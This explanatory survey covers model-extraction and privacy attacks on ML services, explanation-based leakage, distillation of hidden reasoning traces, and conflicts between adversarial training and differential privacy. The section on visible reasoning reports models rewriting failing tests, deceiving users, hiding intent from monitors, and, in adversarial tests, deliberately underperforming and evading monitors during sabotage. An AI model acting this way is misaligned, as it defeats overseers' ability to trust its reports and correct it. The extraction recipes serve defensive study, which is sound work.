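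The noise makes the copies about 9 to 11 percentage points less accurate, but a hospital that the vendor flags by mistake loses 16.8 points. The copied model is also still more accurate than the service. Vendors are likely to make such mistakes because heavy legitimate use can look like copying. Wang and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical systems.

A copier can remove the noise by sending each image many times and averaging the scores. Sixteen queries per image brought a copy back to 60.4%, almost the same as without noise. If the vendor always adds the same noise to the same image, repeating a query doesn't help, but the copier can send slightly altered versions of the image instead.

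Ullah and Khojasteh propose ADS-C, a method that alters the confidence scores without changing the top answer. On three datasets, copies trained on the altered scores lost 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy, while the service itself lost none. But the method gives almost no protection against a copier who knows about it and trains on the top answers alone, which in their tests worked about as well as training on the original scores.

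The service also stays accurate only for customers who ignore the scores. In one of the paper's examples, a model is 92% sure that a picture shows a dog, but the altered scores for "ship" and "dog" are almost equal. If a tumor detector did this, a hospital might send thousands of clear scans to its doctors. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge the harm to anyone who uses the full scores to assess risk. False scores may be worse for these customers than no scores, because they look usable.

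Other methods that alter scores have similar trade-offs. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes these methods as hard to deploy where quality matters, because stronger distortion does more harm to honest users. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that protecting a model without degrading it is particularly difficult when the stakes are high.

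### Limiting queries and choosing clients

Limits on queries do not affect calibration, because they leave the scores accurate. But a hospital may send more than 41 scans in a morning, so no practical limit would protect the simplest models. Copiers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of copying campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which would not stand out among business customers.

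Instead of setting a fixed limit, a vendor can make suspicious queries require more computation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle is harder if the query reveals more about the model. This increased the computing effort by up to 100 times for attackers and up to twofold for regular users. For a hospital, the main drawback is delay. A scan of a rare condition may reveal more about the model than a routine one, and the hospital would then wait longest for the answers it finds hardest to check.

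A vendor can also give full scores only to clients it trusts. This suits a tumor detector better than a public service, because the vendor can identify each hospital and forbid copying in its contract. The hospital still gets the full scores it needs for safety, while strangers get only top answers or nothing. This protection depends on the clients rather than on a number of queries. An attacker who steals one hospital's password gets the full scores and could copy a simple model before anyone noticed.

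## Explanations as a way to copy a model or expose its data

An explanation that shows which pixels affected a tumor detector's output might help a radiologist notice that the detector is responding to a mark one clinic's scanner leaves in the corner of its images. A confidence score of 0.95 would not reveal this, because it gives only the detector's confidence and not the reason for it. The same explanation can also help someone copy the detector, find out whose scans were used to train it, or reconstruct a patient's scan.

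Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compare 25 studies of such attacks: 13 on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on model inversion, with one study counted twice. They conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting and that no defense always works.

### Types of explanation and who needs them

Feature importance gives each input feature a number for its effect on the model's answer. LIME, one way to calculate it, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, collects the model's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

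SHAP, another explanation method, uses Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's answer when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant 50 with no data, 60 with only their income, 40 with only their debt and 45 with both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after debt, so its Shapley value is 7.5. The value for debt is −12.5, the average of −10 and −15. The two values add up to −5, which is the change from 50 to 45.

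A gradient lists how quickly the model's score changes as each feature changes. For an image, software can display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the score most.

A counterfactual is a similar input that gets a different answer, such as the same loan application with less debt. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes a model that predicted that a 33-year-old earned no more than $50,000 a year. In one counterfactual, this person had a doctorate, $33,703 in capital gains and a work week one hour shorter.

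Developers use explanations to find errors, regulators use them to judge whether a model follows the rules, and people affected by a decision use them to understand it (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). Someone refused a loan, for example, also needs to know what to change before applying again. Aïvodji and colleagues read the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as explicitly requiring explanations of automated decisions that significantly affect people.

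According to *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all offer LIME or SHAP on their machine learning platforms. But Allana and colleagues note that ordinary users find feature-based explanations hard to understand. A refused applicant may therefore learn little from a list of Shapley values that an attacker can exploit.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

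A successful attack that uses explanations might have worked nearly as well without them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage as the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it:

Δ = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

Here M is a measure of success, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is whatever else the attacker knows and Q is the number of queries. If an attack identifies 60% of training records from predictions alone and 75% when it also uses explanations, the marginal leakage is 15 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if everything except e stays the same, but many studies also change the number of queries or the method of attack.

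In 2022, Yan and colleagues came close to a fair test by training copies of image classifiers with and without explanations, using the same design for both. Explanations improved the copies by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

### Copying a model from its gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one gradient query gives an attacker all the weights, however many features there are.

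Copying a logistic regression model takes one more step, because its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the score. For example, the model from the section on confidence scores has weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0, 0), it returns a score of 0.622 and a gradient of (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.622 × 0.378, or 0.235, gives the weights, and the log-odds of the score give the bias. Copying the model therefore takes one query, compared with three when only scores are returned.

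Rounding the score also protects the model less when the attacker has the exact gradient. With that gradient and a score rounded to 0.6, the attacker calculates weights of (1.96, −0.98). Three rounded scores without a gradient gave (1.79, −0.81), which is much further from the true weights.

Milli and colleagues also proved a result for neural networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. These units divide the possible inputs into regions within which the gradient is constant.

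1. The attacker picks a random line through the inputs and repeatedly halves a segment of it until two nearby points have different gradients.
2. The difference between the two gradients gives the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign.
3. The attacker repeats this for every unit, then finds the signs by solving a set of linear equations.

The resulting copy gives the same output as the original for every input if the hidden units' weights are linearly independent. For h hidden units, the number of queries grows in proportion to h log h and does not depend on the number of features. Without gradients, it would grow at least in proportion to h times the number of features.

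For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match both the original's predictions and its gradients.

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST (95% accuracy) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (75% accuracy) | About a tenth as many | – |

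This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation fairly well, because the copies with and without gradients had the same design and learned from the same pool of images. It also shows why limits on queries are less useful when a system returns gradients. A gradient for an MNIST image contains at least 784 numbers, one for each pixel, so ten queries give an attacker thousands of numbers.

The advantage was smaller for the larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Because a real attacker may not know the original's design, the researchers also tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18, and gradients helped very little. Both networks are tiny by current standards, so the advantage for today's largest models could be even smaller.

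LIME and SHAP give an attacker less information than a gradient does. The AUTOLYCUS attack uses them to decide which inputs to try next. Oksuz and colleagues report that with 100 queries it closely copied a logistic regression model trained on breast cancer data, but that LIME and SHAP values for individual pixels were not informative enough to copy image models. This may be because a single pixel rarely affects a prediction much, whereas a single tumor measurement can.

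### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows an attacker where the model's answer changes. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who owes $20,000 and says it would have approved a debt of $16,800. If that is the largest debt it would approve, the attacker has found the boundary with one query. An attacker who saw only approvals and refusals would need eight queries to find it to within $100 by repeatedly halving the range from $0 to $20,000.

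Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records. The target model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and each query returned one counterfactual.

| What the copier knows about the training data | Queries | Fidelity of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Its full distribution | 1,000 | 94% to 95% |
| How each feature is distributed, but not how features go together | 1,000 | About 93% |
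| Nothing about its distribution | 1,000 | 84% to 86% |
| Its full distribution, but without counterfactuals | 8,059 | 81% |

The gap between the rows probably overstates the marginal leakage from counterfactuals, because the baseline was weak. In the last row, a copier who knows nothing about the distribution does better with an eighth of the queries, but the copy in that row was right about only 76% of people's incomes. A copy that always answered "no more than $50,000" would do just as well, since about 76% of the people in the dataset earn that little. On a second dataset, the fidelity of the copy without counterfactuals was 71% with one network design and 85% with others.

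Part of the gain may also come from balanced training data, since each refused applicant comes with an approved counterfactual and the copier gets equal numbers of both answers. A copier could also balance the data without counterfactuals, which the experiment does not test. The 93% fidelity is still serious for a bank that wants to keep its model secret.

Fidelity rose further when each query returned several different counterfactuals. Protecting the model therefore conflicts with helping applicants, because someone who cannot quickly pay off a debt may need another option, such as a smaller loan. For some simple models, the copy can be exact. Oksuz and colleagues describe a method that recovers whole decision trees from counterfactuals.

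### Finding out who was in the training data

Training tends to push the boundary between a model's answers away from the records it trains on. Near the boundary, small changes in a feature change the score a lot, so the numbers in an explanation are large and spread out. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) therefore describes an attack that calculates the variance of the numbers in a record's explanation and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variance is below a threshold.

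The logistic regression model shows why this can work. Its gradient is (0.470, −0.235) for a score of 0.622 but only (0.020, −0.010) for a score of 0.99. A vendor that hides the scores but shows gradients therefore still reveals how confident the model is.

The attack worked on shopping records and on records of hospital stays in Texas. It did no better than guessing on the Adult data and on records of diabetic patients. The models for those two datasets were about as accurate on new records as on their training data, so they had probably memorized little. The models trained on photographs had memorized a great deal, but the attack failed on them too because gradients vary so much from one image to the next.

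Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations leaked anything more to an attacker who already knew the model's loss, a measure of its error on the record. But calculating the loss requires the correct answer for the record, which an attacker may not have. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) presents a refined version of the attack, which compares how likely the observed variance would be with and without the record in the training data. Like the original, this version does not need the correct answer.

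Some explanations instead show the training records that most influenced an answer, which discloses those records directly. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset this way when the records had many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities faced a higher risk of exposure.

An attacker can also use the distance between a record and its counterfactual to test whether the record was in the training data. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, needed only one counterfactual per record. They report the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random other record, so 0.5 is chance. Their best result was 0.679, on home equity loan data with CCHVAE, a method that uses a generative model to keep counterfactuals realistic. On the Adult data and on hospital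 records of diabetic patients, the AUC was between 0.497 and 0.510.

The theory predicted that training records would be further from their counterfactuals than other records, but in the attack's best case, which used CCHVAE, they were closer. The researchers suggest this is because generative models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training data. An attacker would first have to find out whether training records are closer or further away, for example by training similar models.

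This attack flagged 5.1% of training records at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of other records. If half of the records an attacker tested were training records, about 84% of the flagged records would be training records (5.1/6.1). If only 1% of the tested records were, the figure would be about 5%.

Attacks on image models have become stronger, but it is less clear how much of their success comes from explanations. Liu and colleagues reached AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.93 by altering the pixels that an explanation ranked as important and recording how the model's confidence fell. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version of the attack which chose image segments without any explanation also did much better than older attacks.

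In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on images and found that some leaked a great deal. Their attack uses only explanations, and they did not compare it with attacks that use predictions alone and predictions plus explanations. Their results therefore measure total leakage, not how much explanations add to what predictions already leak. When they built the attack with training images and other images from the same distribution, it found at most 0.52% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. The much higher figures came after they took the other images from a different distribution, so the attack may have learned partly to recognize the kind of image rather than whether the model had trained on it.

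### Rebuilding the explained record

An explanation can also reveal the record it explains, even if the model never trained on that record. Suppose a bank's linear model adds 0.5 points for every $1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns $50,000. The Shapley value of an applicant's income is then

0.5 × (income in thousands − 50).

If a report gives a Shapley value of −5 for income, anyone who knows the weight and the average can calculate from the report that the applicant earns $40,000. A feature with a weight of zero always has a Shapley value of zero, so the report reveals nothing about the applicant's value for that feature.

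*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2024) describes attacks of this kind on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. One attacker sends inputs from a similar dataset to the service, learns how Shapley values relate to features, and uses that relationship to infer private features from another customer's report. A second attacker, without such a dataset, could still reconstruct most of the private features. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacks were more reliable at recovering features that were more important to the model, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

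Explanations of images carry a similar risk. A saliency map keeps the layout of the original image, and one group reconstructed images better from a prediction and a map than from the prediction alone. Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model did not use those features, because other features were correlated with them. Their attack worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone, and adding predictions to explanations did not consistently improve it.

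### Why switching off explanations is not enough

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation. The examples in the table concern a bank.

| Source of the explanation | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A copier submits invented loan applications | Limit or alter explanations |
| The attacker works it out from predictions | A copier runs LIME on their own computer | Limit predictions as well |
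| Someone else's report leaks | A thief reads an applicant's email to a broker | Restrict access and delete old reports |
| An insider has access | An employee uses tools meant for debugging | Restrict staff access |
| The bank publishes a simplified model | A copier downloads a decision tree that imitates the bank's model | Test it before publication |

If the bank switches off its explanation service, it closes only the first route. Anyone who can query the model can still run LIME, which needs only predictions. Applicants keep the reports they have already received, employees keep their tools, and the bank cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. One study found that a simplified model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does.

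Switching off explanations can still force an attacker to make many more queries. To estimate a gradient from predictions, an attacker changes one feature at a time and records how the score changes. For an MNIST image this takes 785 queries, so ten gradients would take 7,850. But 1,000 ordinary predictions were enough to copy the convolutional network, so the attacker would do better to use those than to estimate gradients. In other attacks, attackers who worked out explanations for themselves kept part of the advantage of having them.

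### Defenses and their cost

Ben Hmida and colleagues reduce leakage by tuning the settings of each explanation method. If a method has no settings to tune, they change the explanation itself by clipping extreme values, then setting weak ones to zero and adding random noise. Across the 15 methods, this approach cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%.

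Some losses were larger, up to 8.4%. After the changes, one method still let the attack identify 20% of training images on one dataset while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. The defense has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers tested it only on images.

The utility figure measures stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that highlighted the same pixels in every scan would be perfectly stable but useless to a radiologist. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise to saliency maps improved their stability score by 88%, while setting weak values to zero made it more than twice as bad. A score that improves this much with added noise is weak evidence that people can still use the explanation to catch errors.

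Other defenses protect against one attack but not another. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an input, defeated Shokri and colleagues' membership attack but gave practically no protection against copying in Milli and colleagues' experiments. Explanations calculated from altered inputs may also be less faithful, because the altered inputs can be unlike anything the model trained on.

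Small changes to an explanation may have almost no effect on attacks that copy the model. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment in which such changes shifted an attack's success by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points. Protecting a model's confidence scores does not protect its explanations either. The attack by Liu and colleagues still reached AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 when a defense called MemGuard altered the scores.

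Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model. This protects the training data, but it doesn't keep the model secret or protect a new customer's record. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it may also move the model's decision boundary, so that people have to do more to get a different decision.

For reports about individuals, ordinary measures such as encryption and early deletion may do more good. They don't make the explanations worse, although an applicant who wants to challenge a decision later will need a copy of the report.

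A bank can also give applicants less precise counterfactuals. The applicant who owed $20,000 had to reduce the debt by $3,200 to get the loan. If the bank rounds this up to $5,000, an applicant who follows the advice will still qualify, but someone trying to copy the model learns only that the boundary is between $15,000 and $20,000. The applicant, however, may pay off $1,800 more than necessary before applying again.

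## Visible reasoning in language models: monitoring against copying

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If a company asks a model to repair a program that fails a test, the trace might include "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test to always pass", while the answer contains only "Every test now passes". Anyone who reads the trace learns that the program is still broken.

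A rival can use the same trace to train its own model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation can also be used to copy a competitor's abilities. The student only has to become good at the same kind of work, not agree with the teacher on every input, and traces help with that. The answer to a physics problem may be a single number, but the trace shows which law the model applied, which attempts failed and how it corrected them.

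### What a monitor can find

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to monitor the reasoning traces of another. The monitor detected models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up when a problem was too hard. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. For example, a model may delete a file to clear clutter or to hide evidence of a mistake, and the trace may show which.

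*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) calls visible reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people can check the reasoning for an intent to misbehave. It also says that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. The opportunity is fragile, since developers could lose it by changing how they train models or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper.

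When OpenAI researchers penalized models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning traces, most of the misbehavior continued, but the models hid their intent, which made the traces less useful for monitoring. Developers therefore have a safety reason not to train traces to look good. If customers can read the traces, though, developers also have a commercial reason to train them that way, because a raw trace can be offensive or embarrassing.

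### OpenAI's decision to hide traces

This concern was part of OpenAI's case for hiding the raw traces of o1, a reasoning model it released in September 2024. Willison quotes the company's explanation in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating the user. It said this required the model to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the traces to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users traces that broke those policies. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

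Monitoring is a weaker reason for secrecy than commercial advantage. It requires OpenAI not to train its models to clean up their reasoning traces, but a company could meet that requirement and still show the traces to users with a warning. Hiding the traces mainly removes the temptation to clean them up. Protecting a commercial advantage does require secrecy, because a rival can train on anything a customer can read.

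Commercial reasoning models generally show users an answer and at most a brief summary of the reasoning, while the company that developed the model can monitor the full trace. OpenAI still treats the raw trace as something to monitor rather than show to users, according to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026). Google's Gemini shows summaries of its thoughts. Anthropic's programming interface returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which outside developers cannot read but send back with the next message so that Claude keeps its context (Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*).

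Traces can also contain information that should not be made public. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study in which researchers decoded 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks that developers had posted in public repositories. They recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords. Together, these amount to about one item per 570 blocks. Some traces contained hazardous information even though the model had refused the request in its final answer.

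Those findings support hiding traces from strangers, but they also show a danger in hiding them from the customer. The developers did not know what was in the blocks they posted. If the traces had been readable, they could have searched them for passwords before sharing the file. Anthropic has since restricted the blocks on several models so that only the account that created them, or a linked account, can use them.

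### Copying campaigns

The copying campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 varied greatly in size and purpose.

| Company that Anthropic blames | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision and, later, Claude's reasoning traces |
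| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic does not describe that campaign as an attempt to get reasoning traces, so hiding them would probably have done little to stop it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the original trace, but a student model can still train on it.

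Bans did not stop the campaigns for long, because new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. In a memo to US lawmakers that month, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)). Google has also reported attempts to extract its models' abilities. An advisory from the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA documents attempts to obtain traces and to find out whether providers had altered their models' behavior to make copying harder, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

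A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 directly targeted hidden reasoning traces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. At that rate, a limit on queries per account would have had little effect. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

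Both companies present copying as a danger to the public as well as to their business. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns of capabilities spreading without the matching safeguards. Their concern is plausible because a copier chooses what to collect and has little reason to collect refusals. If the copier releases the distilled model's weights, nobody can recall them.

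The companies making this argument sell the models that rivals are copying, and distillation may matter less than they suggest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can bring large gains in some areas, particularly where a laboratory lacks a complete training process of its own, but that the benefits are uneven. The article describes most distillation as fairly benign work, such as using a model to refine existing data.

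### How far hiding traces slows a copier

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reported that, in OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate at extracting protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

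If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, collecting 10,000 traces would take about 18,500 attempts on the older model and 5 million on the newer one. Spread over 15,000 accounts, the attempts per account would rise from one or two to about 330, which is much easier to detect. But the test covers attacks that OpenAI knew how to try, and a new method could succeed more often.

Limiting the theft of reasoning traces does not necessarily make copies of a model worse. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate model can write substitute traces from a commercial model's answers and, where available, its summaries. Student models trained on these traces did better in mathematics, science and coding than those trained on the answers and summaries themselves.

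Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that defenses are usually tested right after the student finishes copying. A real copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for solving practice problems. After that step, students trained on data easily obtained from current commercial services improved as much as students trained on full hidden traces. The researchers conclude that a defense probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct an approximate trace.

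OpenAI's results appear to conflict with this. O'Shei reports that students the company trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better with exact traces than with high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only "lightweight" reinforcement learning, and it compared exact traces with summaries rather than with reconstructed traces. Hiding traces may therefore delay a copier who has little computing power for further training, or who wants specialized skills such as hacking, but do much less against a well-funded laboratory.

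Measures against copying also affect honest developers. Copiers often alter earlier messages in a conversation, so Anthropic's interface now rejects altered requests on its newest models unless the developer agrees to drop the affected thinking blocks. The model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. The change can affect software that shortens long conversations or inserts reminders into them. If a company's software adds "do not delete customer records" to the original instructions halfway through a task, its developers may have to find another way to deliver the warning. Anthropic provides alternatives for common edits.

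### Whether traces and summaries are reliable

A trace is useful to a monitor only if it contains information about what the model will do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace leaves out what matters, people and other models cannot understand it, or the monitor misjudges a clear trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures of legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). It cites earlier work showing that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. On easier tasks, a model can reach its answer without doing so, and newer models can do more without a trace.

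Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning traces. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had called it reassuring that they were bad at this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

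This trend weakens the case for showing traces more than it weakens the case for hiding them. A trace that leaves out a plan to cheat can still contain an excellent method for solving the problem, so it may be less useful to a monitor but just as useful to a rival. The decline may be reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models explicitly for monitorability improved it across several settings, but it is still unclear whether the gains would survive further training.

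A summary can obscure misconduct that is clear from the full trace. For example, the trace might clearly show that the model rewrote the failing test, while the summary reads "adjusted the tests and confirmed that they pass". That is accurate, but a busy programmer could easily miss the problem. The distillation experiments offer only indirect evidence of such omissions. OpenAI's student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries, so the summaries omitted something useful, but this does not show how often a summary omits a sign of misconduct.

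### Who loses when only the developer reads the trace

A company that uses someone else's model in its own service depends on the developer's monitoring. OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This could catch a model trying to disable its own restrictions. But OpenAI may not know that a particular hospital must keep a certain folder until a lawsuit ends, so a plan to delete it could look like ordinary tidying. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to trace what an agent is doing, since the reasoning often gives the first sign that something is going wrong.

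The developer could let a deployer write its own rules, then check the raw trace against those rules and return only an alert. The alert would reveal much less than the trace. A copier could still learn about a trace by writing many rules, each testing for one detail, so the developer would have to limit the number of rules.

Outside researchers without special access can no longer check the developer's account. They can read a summary but cannot compare it with the trace, and they cannot easily confirm whether a new model's traces have become less informative.

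People affected by a decision may lose the chance to correct a mistake when the model's reasoning is hidden. Suppose a benefits office screens claims with a model, and the hidden trace includes the conclusion that a doctor's letter is probably forged because the signature is in an unusual place. The only reason given for the refusal is "insufficient evidence". The claimant could have asked the doctor to confirm the letter, but neither the claimant nor the office knows that the signature was the problem.

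The office could switch to an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi, run it on its own computers, and read its whole trace. If Anthropic is right that models built by copying lack the original's safeguards, an office that chose an open-weight model built that way could see more of its reasoning but would have to supply more of the protection itself.

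## Protections inside one model that weaken each other

Some conflicts arise during training. Suppose a hospital wants its tumor detector to resist tampered scans, protect the privacy of the patients whose records it was trained on, and carry a hidden mark that proves who owns it. Training methods exist for each of these security requirements, but they can undo one another. They can also make the detector less accurate, which is a safety problem.

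### Three protections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Adversarial training teaches the model to get such inputs right by solving

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖a‖ ≤ r of loss(f_θ(x + a), y) ].

Here x is a training input, y its correct answer, θ the model's parameters, a the alteration and r its largest permitted size. At each step, the training software searches for the alteration that causes the most error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

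The limit that differential privacy puts on each record's influence depends on two numbers, ε and δ. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Ignoring δ, which is usually tiny, adding one patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to about 2.7 when ε is 1 and up to almost 3,000 when ε is 8.

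The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how a model learns from each batch of records. It calculates a gradient for each record, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change based on that record. It then shortens ("clips") any gradient above a set length, sums the results, and adds random noise before updating the model.

The owner of a model can watermark it by adding perhaps 100 unrelated images with random labels to the training data. A model trained independently is unlikely to give those labels, so the owner can test a suspected copy by submitting the images to it.

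### Adversarial training and membership leakage

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested whether adversarial training makes membership inference easier. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with each pixel altered by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Half of the images the attacker had to classify came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

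| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on altered test images | Accuracy of best membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, standard (PGD) | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, distributional | 90.1% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial, difference-based | 88.0% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

Leakage also rose on photographs of faces and of clothing, and with three other defenses that mathematically guarantee robustness. The attack figures are somewhat favorable to the attacker, because the researchers chose the confidence thresholds that worked best, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

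This is probably because training can enforce robustness only around the images it uses. The standard adversarially trained model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker can therefore alter a record and check whether the model still gives the right answer with high confidence. If it does, the record was probably in the training data.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images also affects safety. The standard method of adversarial training raised errors on these images from 5% to almost 13%. If all errors were equally harmful, the training would reduce total harm only when attackers altered more than about 14% of images (7.8/54.4). If an error caused by an attacker did ten times as much harm, because the attacker chose when it happened, the threshold would fall to about 1.6%. A camera on a public road might face that many attacks,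 but a scanner inside a hospital probably would not.

### Private training and rare cases

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that differentially private training reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. In one experiment, they reduced the number of 8s in the MNIST training data from 5,851 to 500. A model trained without differential privacy recognized 97% of 8s, but one trained with it, at an ε of 6.23, recognized 77%. For the digit 2, which remained common, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%.

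Clipping and noise both lower accuracy on 8s. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on their gradients. Early in training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits, so clipping to a length of 1 removed more of what the model could learn from 8s. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%. Adding noise as well, which can easily outweigh a few short gradients, reduced it to 77%.

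The same pattern appeared for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English, and several less common groups of animals and plants. Rarity did not fully determine the loss, since the private model still did well on reptiles, which were also relatively rare in the data.

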